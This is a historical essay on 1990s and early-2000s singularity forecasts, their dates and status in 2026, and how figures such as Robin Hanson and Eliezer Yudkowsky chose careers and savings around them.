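# Life decisions made on early singularity predictions, and how they turned out

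## Who expected a singularity soon, and when did they say it would come?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which smarter-than-human intelligence changes the world so fast that ordinary forecasts stop working. In the 1990s and early 2000s, a small number of programmers, philosophers and futurists, many in the United States and most in touch by email, expected to live through one. Some thought it would come within ten years. A few made decisions about their careers, savings or families with that in mind. How sensible those decisions were depends partly on which event these people expected, by what year, and whether the year was a forecast or a goal.

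They relied on an argument that goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good wrote that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could then design even better ones. He called the result an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement an AI makes to itself makes the next one easier.

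Many later readers met the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, wrote for a NASA symposium. He thought superhuman intelligence might arise in computers, in computer networks, in people working very closely with computers, or through biological improvement of the brain. He expected any of these to make the world as different from the human past as humans are from animals, and to force forecasters to discard their models.

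The meaning of "singularity" soon broadened. In a July 2001 email, *Re: What is the singularity?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI and the boldest of the early forecasters, complained that people had begun to use the word for the rapid pace of change in general, which he said was not its historical meaning. The email reprinted a letter he had sent to a programmers' magazine. In a 2002 post, he insisted that the term meant technology improving on human intelligence, and dismissed the other usage as a "mutant spinoff meme".

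Forecasters were predicting different events, which matters for anyone checking the old dates. Some meant a computer as powerful as a brain. Others meant a machine as capable as a person, a machine more capable than any person, or the upheaval that would follow. These events could be years apart, so a forecaster could be right about one and wrong about another.

### The people and their mailing lists

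Most of the people who took early dates for the singularity seriously were transhumanists, who believe people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and other biological limits. In the 1990s they gathered mainly on the email list of the Extropy Institute, a Californian organisation centred on the philosopher Max More. Its members called themselves extropians and leaned strongly libertarian.

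Jim McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper the *Observer*, found that the institute was an upstairs office in More's apartment. It had about 360 paid-up members, another 500 or so people followed the list, and More admitted it was just scraping by. Many members had arrived through cryonics, the practice of preserving dead people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later. McClellan heard a great deal about immortality, space travel and copying minds into computers, but he recorded no dates for any of it, and a committed extropian in 1995 need not have expected the world to change by 2005.

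Other groups overlapped with this one. The Foresight Institute promoted the ideas of Eric Drexler, the engineer who had proposed molecular nanotechnology, in which machines would build objects atom by atom. The SL4 list (short for "Shock Level Four") opened in February 2000 for people who wanted to discuss superintelligent AI specifically. On 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Atkins). Yudkowsky was also a Foresight senior associate, and he announced the new charity's tax-exempt status in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*.

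This closeness makes agreement among the forecasts weaker evidence. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, traced 18 of the 65 forecasts in one collection to what he called a "relatively tight-knit group of futurists" on or near the Extropians and SL4 lists. These futurists had read the same essays and argued with each other for months, so when several of them named similar years, they had not reached those years independently. Muehlhauser also warned that contractors working with MIRI had assembled the collection, and might have found the forecasts of their own social circle more easily than anyone else's.

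### How they arrived at early dates

An estimate of when a given level of AI will arrive is now usually called a timeline, and a short timeline is about ten years or less. People in this period arrived at their timelines in three main ways.

The most common forecasting method was to extrapolate computer power. The forecaster estimates how many operations per second a human brain performs, then extends the trend in computing speed to find the year when computers will match it. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He estimated that the brain performs ten trillion operations per second (ten teraops), and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030.

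The weak point in forecasts based on computer speed is the estimate of the brain's computing power. Vinge described a workshop in August 1992 at which most participants accepted Moravec's view that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more than people generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If speed doubled every two years from 1992, computers would make up a factor of a thousand in about twenty years, by 2012, and a factor of ten billion in about sixty-six, by 2058. The hardware would still need software, which Vinge expected to involve many false starts and therefore to arrive only when computers were substantially more powerful than the brain.

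Yudkowsky added a twist in an essay of 1996, "Staring Into the Singularity". Suppose computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research. Now let computers as capable as humans take over. After the first doubling the researchers themselves run twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

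In Yudkowsky's essay, computing speed in theory becomes infinite four years after machines reach human level, so the date of the singularity depends almost entirely on when they reach it. A version in circulation in September 1998 put human-equivalent computers at around 2035. A later revision, which AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* records under the essay's original year, put the singularity itself at 2021. After giving that date, in a passage the blogger Papworth copied out, Yudkowsky added that he would personally "like to do it sooner".

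Nanotechnology was a second possible route to a singularity. Machines that place single atoms could build computers far more powerful than any existing ones, and superhuman AI might follow quickly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 1998 that either nanotechnology or superhuman AI would fairly soon lead to the other. Yudkowsky saw nanotechnology mainly as a weapon. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel's 2022 critique of his forecasting record, quotes his reasoning from 1999. Yudkowsky noted that laboratories could already turn any DNA sequence into a protein, and that atomic probes could position single atoms and had just formed chemical bonds. He concluded that a small amount of the right information might bring nanotechnology "overnight". He understood Drexler's rough estimate to be 2013, but his own guess was "no later than 2010", and he feared that someone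 would then use nanotechnology to destroy the planet.

That fear shaped the third way, which was to build the AI oneself. "Seed AI" then meant a first AI designed to start the process of self-improvement. It could begin well below human ability if it could redesign itself and then use the gain to redesign itself again. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed to build one by releasing a basic AI architecture as open-source software and letting an industry grow around it. Within a year, he thought he understood the problem well enough to drop the industry plan and rely on a private research team.

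This kind of date differs from Moravec's because it depends on money, staff and whether somebody's design is sound, and the person who names it may also have to meet it. Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target, with 2005 preferable, and explained that this was "not the most likely date" but the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies. A reader who saw only the years could easily mistake them for predictions.

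### The forecasts themselves

Earlier predictions had also failed. In 1962, Good guessed that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978. Muehlhauser documents that by 1970 Good had moved his guess to 1994, give or take ten years.

Vinge knew about this history. The science writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. So after giving his own estimate of thirty years, Vinge added specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Thirty years from the symposium of March 1993 ends in March 2023, so this window runs seven years past his first estimate. It also has an earliest date, which people who quote the paper tend to forget. A reader in 1993 who took the window seriously had at least a decade of ordinary life to plan for, and perhaps nearly four decades.

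Vinge also described what would happen if his prediction failed. If the brain turned out to be much more powerful than supposed, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips, and nothing would ever "wake up". In *The Technological Singularity* (2010), the notes for a conference talk, he reported that friends now asked him whether things were on schedule. He kept the same earliest and latest dates for the singularity, and called it the most likely outcome for the near future short of a catastrophe.

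In 1988, Moravec wrote that he expected machines to reach human-level intelligence in forty years, which would be 2028.

Yudkowsky's predicted dates changed more than anyone's, and they got earlier. In 1998 he owned T-shirts reading "Singularity 2005", but he called that date a target and said his actual guess was the same as Vinge's, 2005 to 2030. In 1999 he called 2020 the most realistic estimate for a seed AI to take off, and expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. By January 2001 he was talking about 2008. Jim Fehlinger, a member of the Extropians list, remarked that the date had moved from 2035 to 2025, and now to a year when he would not yet have retired or paid off his mortgage.

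Yudkowsky's reply of 17 January 2001, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, gave four reasons for the change. The main one was that he believed he had worked out how to build a seed AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers, whereas he had earlier imagined the whole human race pooling its machines. Second, he had cut his estimate of the computing power required by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand. He reasoned that because neurons fire only about 200 times a second, the brain has to do in parallel what a fast chip can do in sequence, and much of its apparent power only makes up for its slow parts. Third, nanotechnology and, to a lesser extent, cognitive science and commercial AI had progressed faster than he expected. Finally, he had stopped asking how absurd it was to imagine himself collecting Social Security, the American state pension, and started asking how soon he needed to do things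 if he wanted to do them before the singularity.

His first reason was his confidence in a design that nobody had built. Only the claims about nanotechnology, cognitive science and commercial AI concern events that other people could have checked. He still told Fehlinger not to rely on escaping the mortgage, because his range of dates ran to 2020. But he now thought 2025 was so far past the expected date that Fehlinger could count on the singularity having happened by then.

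The Singularity Institute published much the same range. Its best guess, which Garfinkel dates to 2001, was that its final-stage AI would pass human level between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". It added that this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding. Yudkowsky later explained that he had reached his own range of 2005 to 2020 by starting from his real guess, 2008 to 2015, and pushing both ends outward until a singularity outside them seemed unlikely. He was therefore quite confident in the final range, despite the institute's disclaimer.

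The best-known forecaster of the next few years, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, placed the event much further off. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he used hardware trends to predict human-level AI by 2029, and kept the word "singularity" for a larger change around 2045. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought even this was too soon and placed superintelligent AI, as a possibility, about a century away. Bostrom had been more tentative than either Kurzweil or Yudkowsky. In his 1997 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he argued that superintelligence was plausible in the first third of the twenty-first century, and warned that the trend in chip density would stop being a reliable guide long before engineers reached the ultimate physical limits. In 2008 he added, as AI Impacts notes, that he did not put the probability above one half.

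### The "cast-iron guarantee" of July 2001

Yudkowsky made the most confident statement in the record in mid-2001, when he was about twenty-one, in a discussion of life extension on the Extropians list. He had told the other members that he worried only about whether his grandparents would live to see the singularity. Anyone under forty, he wrote, had "essentially" a "cast-iron guarantee" of not dying of old age. He added that they might still be killed by a truck, by a heart attack at fifty, or by "goo" (runaway nanotechnology) eating an artery.

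A member who posted under the name Reason replied that such an absolute claim did not sound plausible and was beginning to look like faith in technology. Even if the science went well, he wrote, it would take time to try treatments and find out whether they work.

In his reply of 10 July 2001, *Re: life extension advocacy plans*, Yudkowsky said that he too was nervous about making mistaken predictions, but that a singularity as late as 2030 was too remote for him to give it any real probability. He expected matters to be settled within the decade, though he called a delay until 2020 a real possibility if something unexpected went wrong. He thought too many "hammer-blows" were due to hit the world in the next ten years, let alone twenty, for the outcome to remain undecided until 2030, and he wrote that these "may kill us" or "may save us."

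The guarantee is grimmer than it sounds out of context, because he promised only that old age would not kill his readers. Human extinction by 2015 would have fulfilled that promise as well as a cure for ageing, and he did not say in the email that people under forty would survive.

His grounds are also unusual. He wrote that he had put his "ear to the ground" and heard a world that was "already trembling", and that he was not extrapolating exponential trends because such predictions do sometimes go wrong. When Reason invited somebody to set out numbers and facts on either side, Yudkowsky asked what good they would do. He argued that if the figures have enough slack to prove anything, mathematical projection is the wrong tool. The workshop estimates of brain power show that this is a fair criticism of extrapolating trends, but it leaves his date resting on one person's feel for several technologies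 at once, which an outsider can't check. He added that he felt no anxiety at all about looking like an idiot in thirty years.

Someone who read that message at thirty-nine is now sixty-four or sixty-five. The late estimate of 2020 was wrong. The guarantee itself has barely been tested, because few people die of old age at sixty-five and its outer limit of 2030 is still three years away.

### Extropians who disagreed

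Reason's doubts were familiar on the list. In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate on Vinge's paper and later published it as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He invited more than thirty people, including Good, Moravec, Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Hanson wrote that once Vinge had softened his claim that the future after a singularity is unknowable, the central issue was timing.

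Hanson meant the speed of the change as much as its date. He argued that people improving their own intelligence would make the easy improvements first, and that later ones would be harder. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers far more productive for decades, yet chips were not improving any faster, because the design problems had become harder as the engineers became more capable. He applied the same point to Yudkowsky's series of shrinking intervals. If the time needed to double computer speed depends on how much thinking goes into the task, the large growth in the number of people working on it should already have shortened that time, and he doubted that it had. Yudkowsky answered that he had offered the series to illustrate positive feedback, never as a technical argument, and that his real case rested on nanotechnology, quantum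 computing and improvements in the quality of thought.

Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, defended Vinge on different grounds. He argued that computers might so far have been too small a part of the world's total brainpower to show an effect. The past would stop being a guide once they made up most of it, in a few decades, if their problem-solving methods were as good as human ones. Hanson replied that even then growth might settle at a doubling every two years, which would be extraordinary by historical standards but perhaps still short of Vinge's scenario.

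Max More, the movement's leading figure, was also a sceptic. He was sure that human-level AI would come at some point but doubted that a sudden leap would follow, because even a very fast thinker has to wait for experiments, raise money and persuade other people to cooperate. He thought large gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries, and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". The Australian writer Damien Broderick, who had published a book about the singularity the year before, thought the steep part of the curve would not come within the next decade.

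Yudkowsky was the outlier, expecting a singularity because he thought he could bring it about himself. He wrote that with computing power equal to one human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could produce an AI with superhuman scientific ability within five years. The singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

Vinge was less certain than his admirers. Asked what he would bet on, he ranked a very fast takeoff first and no singularity at all second, ahead of every gentler version. He thought programmers might never learn to manage the complexity of the software. Hanson ended the exchange somewhat frustrated, having concluded that Vinge's concept amounted to big changes once superhuman minds exist, and that Vinge held dramatic opinions about the timing that he would not elaborate or defend.

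In October 2000 the list was still divided. Andrew Lias wrote that an intelligence explosion might happen by 2020, in 2520, or tomorrow, and that it was foolish to assert a date when AI researchers had so often embarrassed themselves. Eugene Leitl (2000), in *Re: Eliezer S. Yudkowsky' whopper*, found this too harsh and argued that one could at least assign probabilities. He put the peak slightly after 2020, assuming no major war or other global disaster, and said he would be surprised if nothing had happened by 2050. He added that if he was wrong, people could call him at his home for the elderly or leave a note by the dewar, the insulated flask in which a cryonics company stores its patients.

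A person on the Extropians list in 2000 or 2001 could choose among several timelines. Someone who planned around a singularity in 2008 was following one of the forecasters who expected it soonest, whose date conflicted with the stated views of several people at the centre of the movement.

### Where the dates stand in December 2026

A target can be missed without anyone having made a false prediction, and a window stays open until its last year has gone.

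| Forecaster and year | Date named | Kind of date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Human-level machines in 2028 | Best guess | Not yet due |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence within thirty years, so by March 2023 | Outer limit | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Window | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 essay, later revision | Singularity in 2021 | Calculation from a trend | Failed |
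| Bostrom, 1997 | Superintelligence by about 2033 | Plausible window | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Nanotechnology by 2010 | Best guess | Failed |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Seed AI takes off in 2020 | Best guess | Failed |
| Yudkowsky, 1999–2000 | Seed AI by 2010, preferably 2005 | Target | Missed |
| Leitl, 2000 | Most likely slightly after 2020, surprising if after 2050 | Peak and outer limit | Open |
| Singularity Institute, 2001 | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Window with best guess | Failed |
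| Yudkowsky, July 2001 | Within the decade, or 2020 at the late end | Best guess and late case | Failed |
| Yudkowsky, July 2001 | Everything settled before 2030 | Outer limit | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 | Best guess | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity around 2045 | Best guess | Not yet due |

The prediction in Vinge's first entry did not come true as he worded it in the body of the paper, where he wrote that he expected superhuman intelligence to be created within thirty years. His abstract promised only the "technological means" to create it in that time, and someone could argue that the methods in use by early 2023 will turn out to have been those means.

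Most of the failed forecasts came from Yudkowsky and his institute, and they depended on nanotechnology or on a small team building a seed AI. Nobody has built the machines Drexler described, which would assemble things atom by atom, and no private group has written a compact program that rewrote itself to superhuman ability on a cluster of ordinary computers. The forecasts that could still come true are largely from people who based them on the growth of computing power and expected a singularity to take several decades.

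Those forecasts are still open, and recent progress in AI lends them some support. AI systems now finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, solve mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, and do a growing share of the research used to build their successors. That research is part of the loop Good described, though people are still involved in it. Progress has not yet become so fast that ordinary forecasts stop working. Most people still go to work and people still die of old age, but Moravec's year is two years away and Vinge's window has four years left.

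## Who chose a career or left education because of these predictions?

Only a few people have described choosing their work because they expected advanced AI soon. The two fullest accounts come from Robin Hanson, the economist who organised the 1998 debate on Vinge's paper, and Yudkowsky. Hanson left graduate school during an earlier AI boom and later became a prominent sceptic about near-term AI. Yudkowsky has spent his career on the singularity and its dangers, but the dates he expected explain less of that choice than they might seem to.

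### Robin Hanson leaves Chicago

In 1982 or 1983, Hanson was a graduate student at the University of Chicago, working towards a doctorate in the philosophy of science that required a master's degree in physics. In the physics library he came across articles by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat about Eurisko, a program designed to discover new ideas and rules of thumb on its own. At the time, the news media were saying that AI was about to transform jobs and the economy.

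In 1984 Hanson gave up the doctorate, left Chicago with two master's degrees and went to Silicon Valley. Decades later, in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he described his younger self as naive and "impressionable", and said he went "roughly believing the gushy forecasts". He had also read Ted Nelson and wanted to work on his idea of publishing the world's documents as hypertext, with links between them.

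The forecasts he believed were more about jobs and the economy than superhuman minds, and he mentions no particular year for them, so he is a forerunner of the people who planned around a singularity. He is also recalling events from long ago, and his account suits his present view that people are too easily carried away by AI booms. Still, he says directly that he believed the forecasts and moved because of them, which few others in this history do.

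The AI boom Hanson joined relied heavily on expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules, and it faded within a few years. He spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, according to his George Mason University faculty profile, *Robin D. Hanson*. From 1988 he also developed prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. In 1990 he helped design the first such market inside a company, at Xanadu, which was trying to build Nelson's hypertext system. He later earned a doctorate in social science at the California Institute of Technology and became an economist.

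He was wrong about AI but right about hypertext, although the World Wide Web, which he dates to 1994, was not Nelson's system. His lasting work was in neither field, but he built his first corporate market at a hypertext company, so the move helped his later career in a way he could not have planned.

His experience of the 1980s fits the argument he now makes against short timelines. By his count, a wave of excitement about AI has come roughly every thirty years. He judges these waves by how past predictions turned out. He thinks outsiders cannot judge them by who wins the debates, because enthusiasts study the subject closely while most sceptics have other things to do. If the same prediction has failed five times, he would give the next one perhaps a one in five chance at most.

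Robin Hanson said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* in September 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. He also argued against choosing a career in AI safety that early. He said that nobody in the year 1000 could have done useful work on nuclear war or social media addiction, and that it makes sense to build up a research field only shortly before people need it.

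He accepted that this depends on how progress happens. If human-level AI came in one sudden jump, at an unknown time, after an average wait of two hundred years, the chance of it arriving next year would be half a per cent, which he thought high enough to justify preparing now. But if progress consists of many small steps and researchers are only halfway, the chance that they finish in the next few years is much lower. He believed the second description fitted AI, and that nearly all experienced researchers would agree they were not close.

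Hanson moved too early in 1984, but his 2019 advice that students wait for clearer signs was probably too cautious. AI has progressed much faster since 2019 than would be expected if the wait were a century long. A student who took his advice that year would have missed several years in which the field grew quickly.

### Did Yudkowsky leave school because of the singularity?

Yudkowsky attended neither high school nor college. He once expected a singularity by about 2008, but that was not why he skipped high school, because he had left school before he formed that expectation.

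Eliezer Yudkowsky was born in September 1979, so he would have reached the usual age for starting high school in 1993 or 1994. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, an autobiographical post from September 2008 (GreaterWrong, 2008), he wrote that he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996. He also wrote that at eleven he had expected to work on nanotechnology. He was therefore already planning to change the world through technology when he heard of a singularity, and the idea gave him a different technology to work on.

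Eliezer Yudkowsky's decision to work on the singularity is unusually well documented, because he described it twice, ten years apart. The first account, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), is an email he wrote at eighteen. He had borrowed a book of Vinge's stories from the library, and on page 47 he read that history would reach a point where extrapolation breaks down. He recalls thinking that Vinge was right, and then "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." He published his first essay on the subject within months. His 2008 account is less dramatic. He says he did not jump out of his chair, but he again recalls knowing at once what his life's work would be.

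The first account was written within about two years of the event and the second agrees with it, so there is little reason to doubt that the idea changed his plans. But neither account gives a year for the singularity. The passage he quotes from Vinge has no date, and he was struck by the idea that smarter-than-human intelligence would change the future more than any new material could. In the 1998 email he wrote that his commitment hardly depended on whether human life had meaning or whether people would survive the singularity, and that this held for probabilities anywhere between 0 and 90 per cent.

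Yudkowsky's dates for the singularity could have mattered more when he reached college age, in about 1997. In August 1999 a member of the Extropians list, astonished that he was only nineteen, asked which college he attended and what he was studying. Yudkowsky replied that the question "incorporates a false assumption". Asked about his career goal, he wrote, "The Singularity, of course." He expected to find work as a programmer through a temp agency and do "The Job" in his spare time, and joked that having no life would keep his expenses down.

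At that point Yudkowsky hoped to build a seed AI by 2010, and a four-year degree would have used up a good part of the time. This may have contributed to his skipping college, though he doesn't say that it did. He had already taught himself for years without high school, which he did not miss because of the forecast, and he might well have skipped college anyway. He later gave an unrelated reason for doubting its value. When the science writer John Horgan asked him whether college was overrated, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he answered that economists had good grounds for calling it mostly a positional good, meaning something people value because it places them ahead of others.

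Without a degree, he had no ordinary way into academic research, but he did not want to enter it anyway. In *My Best and Worst Mistake*, he recalled writing off academic AI as a "sick, dead field" because its researchers had promised too much. He also believed that intelligence was too complicated for any simple mathematics to describe. So he read cognitive psychology, neuroanatomy, evolutionary biology and some AI, and when he had what seemed like a bright idea, he kept looking for what else was needed.

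By 2008 he thought that the reading had served him well, but that dismissing mathematics had been one of his worst mistakes. He blamed that mistake partly on having read too few AI books, and the wrong ones. A university course might have corrected it sooner, so not taking one probably did set him back somewhat.

### The Singularity Institute changes its aim

At seventeen or eighteen, Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible because he assumed it would be good. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* sets out his reasoning from 1997. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility can be ignored when deciding what to do. If life does have a meaning, people have failed to find it, but a superintelligence could. He therefore concluded that building one was the right choice.

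If somebody objected that such a machine might wipe out humanity, he would answer that either this was the right thing to do, or nothing was right or wrong, in which case there was no reason not to build the machine. He later thought the argument had more flaws than he could count. The main one was the assumption that whatever moves an arbitrary mind to act must be the same as what people mean by "right".

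In *Raised in Technophilia*, he recalled first having a deadline in 1997 or 1998, during a debate about whether people could defend themselves against nanotechnology. Others proposed unbreakable walls of diamond-like material. He pointed out that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, and that attack had been easier than defence since 1945. He realized for the first time that all intelligent life from Earth could die out. He decided that AI had to come before nanotechnology, so he should work on it at full speed, "Just like I'd been originally planning to do, but now, with a different reason."

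This is the best evidence on whether a forecast led him to choose his career. He chose the work in 1996 and adopted the nanotechnology deadline as a further argument for it a year or two later. The deadline mainly affected how fast he tried to work and which methods he considered.

In July 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's official purpose until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By "Friendly" he meant an AI with goals that are good for people, so safety was part of the stated aim from the beginning. But the institute intended to build the AI itself, and in July 2001 it began developing a programming language for it, called Flare, under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin.

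A message Yudkowsky wrote in December 2002 shows how lack of money and a sense of urgency led the institute to work on AI. He wrote that he would also like to see research on making people more intelligent, and that he would give his ideas to anyone who could provide at least $100 million a year and solve the legal problems with the Food and Drug Administration, the American medicines regulator. But nobody was giving the idea enough attention to fund it, he wrote, and "Moore's Law goes on ticking". Moore's law is the trend for chips to hold more components each year, and he feared that it would keep bringing AI closer whether or not people were ready.

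Around the same time, he changed his mind about building AI quickly. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he wrote that in late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw what they would have done, to the extent that they were coherent enough to do anything. He realised that he had been avoiding a change of plan for six years, and that he had to stop and say he did not know how to build a safe AI.

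He found it hard to say that he wasn't ready to write code, because the public and other researchers took people seriously if they had programmers at work, or at least claimed to be ready to start once they had funding. A person who admitted to not being ready looked like everyone else who couldn't build an AI. He suspected that he had also been unwilling to lose what felt like progress towards the intelligence explosion. If so, his short timeline made it harder for him to notice that his plan was bad.

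The institute changed more gradually than the sudden conversion the essay describes. It cancelled Flare in 2003, but in April of that year Yudkowsky was still looking for "extremely bright programmers" and hoped to attract them with a book about rational thinking. The institute's official purpose did not change until 2007, and the new one still included developing a safe, self-modifying AI. In 2008 the institute gave a grant to OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI, led by the institute's director of research, Ben Goertzel. Goertzel gave up that post in 2010, after the institute had turned away from OpenCog. In 2013 the institute's stated purpose finally became to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", and to build one only if necessary.

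Two AI researchers criticised the new approach in comments on the 2008 essay. Goertzel thought it was less unusual than Yudkowsky supposed, because many academics study AI problems in theory before trying to build anything. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, thought it would fail. He expected the safety problem to take longer to solve than the first powerful AI would take to build. A small group attempting a harder version of the task with fewer of the available methods would, he thought, probably not finish first and so be unlikely to affect the future.

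Yudkowsky answered that other researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding even the basic problems he had worked out. He wrote that researchers had to ignore their rivals and "the ticking clock" completely to see what the problem required. In 2002 he had given the advance of Moore's law as a reason to work on AI, but in 2008 he thought attention to time pressure was one of the things that misled researchers.

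### Other possible cases

Many other people in these circles worked on AI, but that doesn't show that they acted on a predicted date. Goertzel, the obvious candidate, helped run Webmind before he joined the institute. Webmind was a New York company that tried to build a thinking machine and collapsed in 2001. Somebody who believes general AI is possible has a reason to start such a company whether he expects success in five years or fifty, so Goertzel's work there is not evidence that a predicted date influenced him. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky mentions AI founders who had raised venture capital by "promising returns in five years", but he doesn't name them, and they may not have believed the date they promised.

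Ideas about the singularity also appeared in business plans. In a message to the SL4 list in April 2000, the chief executive of a start-up called Fact Technologies proposed to extend human control of the universe through "successive legions of Vinge-style" automation. He gave no date and didn't say whether he founded the company because of Vinge or borrowed the language afterwards.

The Singularity Institute's early workers are more likely to have acted on its predicted dates, since they joined when it publicly expected to succeed by about 2010. The *Timeline* records that Myshkin took over Flare, that Christian Rovner became volunteer coordinator in 2002, and that Tyler Emerson became executive director and Michael Anissimov advocacy director in 2004. It does not give their reasons or mention what other work they turned down. Some may just have wanted an interesting job at a small charity.

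One anonymous reader, who commented on the 2008 essay as Pinprick, came closer to describing a loss. Pinprick wrote of having had to say "I'm not ready" a few years earlier, which meant leaving the rat race and accepting a lower standard of living. The reason Pinprick gave was a lack of progress they could believe in. This sounds like the story of somebody who gave up a career for an ambitious project, but Pinprick did not say what the project was or whether a predicted date had anything to do with it.

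### Have these careers aged badly?

A career can turn out well even if the forecast that led to it was wrong. Hanson had two master's degrees and could program, so he could earn a living when AI disappointed him and return to university later. His qualifications served as a hedge, limiting his loss if his expectations proved wrong, even if he never thought of them that way. Yudkowsky could program too, but he had no qualifications and would have had fewer options if his bet had failed.

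Yudkowsky's bet failed on its original terms, because the singularity did not come when he expected and his institute never built an AI. Garfinkel's impression, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, was that a "dramatic and confident belief" about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's professional life, and that the older beliefs had turned out wrong. Yet AI companies, universities and governments now employ people to work on the problem he took up in his early twenties. Yudkowsky has earned his living as a full-time research fellow at the institute, which depends mainly on individual donors.

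The verdict on Yudkowsky's career also depends on when it is made. In 2009 two former employees stole $118,803 from the institute. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend the institute to donors. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, agreed with Karnofsky's complaints about its past competence. A sensible observer could have concluded then, twelve years after the institute's founding, that Yudkowsky had wasted his twenties. The case for his career is much stronger in 2026 because AI has advanced so far, mostly through other people's work.

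He chose the work before he had a deadline, so the early date doesn't explain why he entered the field so soon. Somebody who expected superhuman AI in 2040 could also have finished a degree in 2001 and still been among the first to study its dangers. The short timeline made him hurry, and he spent several years on designs that he later thought would have been disastrous if they had worked.

His mistaken contempt for academic AI led him to read widely in other sciences during that time, and the reading remained useful after he dropped the contempt. He concluded that the results of a choice depend on what a person does, however clever their reasons. By the same reasoning, a wrong singularity date does less damage to someone who responds by learning a skill than to someone who decides there is no time to learn anything.

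Yudkowsky told Horgan that the institute's efforts would be wasted if there were never an intelligence explosion, if the methods that control weaker AIs also worked on superhuman ones, or if every sufficiently advanced AI turned out to be good. None of these conditions depends on the date of an intelligence explosion. The growth of AI safety as a profession shows that many people now share his concern, but they could all be mistaken about these conditions.

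A larger problem is that Hanson and Yudkowsky are easy to study because they became well known. Yudkowsky recognized this in 2008, when he wrote that if he had "fallen into a true dead end", his readers would probably not be hearing from him. Suppose fifty people had left university in 2000 to prepare for a singularity, and two had become prominent. A historian working from books, interviews and faculty pages would find those two, and might conclude that leaving had usually turned out well. The other forty-eight might have returned to finish their degrees, taken ordinary programming jobs or struggled for years, and few would have had a reason to write about it.

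The number of people who made such choices could be five or five hundred, and the failures could be mild or severe. Famous cases cannot show how these choices usually turned out. Researchers would get a much better idea by tracing the roughly 360 people who paid for Extropy Institute membership in 1995 and asking what each had given up and what they did next.

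## Did they stop saving for retirement, and what did it cost?

A few people who expected a singularity cut back their retirement saving, and a few others said they saw no point in it. More seem to have kept saving. The evidence is one sentence about a small charity's staff, a conversation a blogger remembered, and comments on an internet forum. None of it includes an account balance from later life, so any figure for the cost is an estimate.

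Most of these people were American, and many Americans save for retirement through a 401(k), an account offered by their employer. Workers pay in part of their salary before income tax, and many employers add a matching contribution. Anyone who withdraws the money before about age sixty normally pays a penalty. Someone who thought in 2001 that the world would change beyond recognition by 2010 had good reason to question locking money away until 2040.

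### The Singularity Institute and the Foresight Institute

In *Planning for the End of the Era* (2011), Joshua Fox wrote that employees of the Singularity Institute had "no retirement savings plan". Fox worked at IBM and was a research associate of the institute. He admired the employees, who were trying to make a good singularity more likely, because he thought they were backing their beliefs with their own money.

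Fox knew the organisation, but his sentence could mean either that the institute offered no 401(k) or that its employees weren't saving at all. He named nobody and gave no figures.

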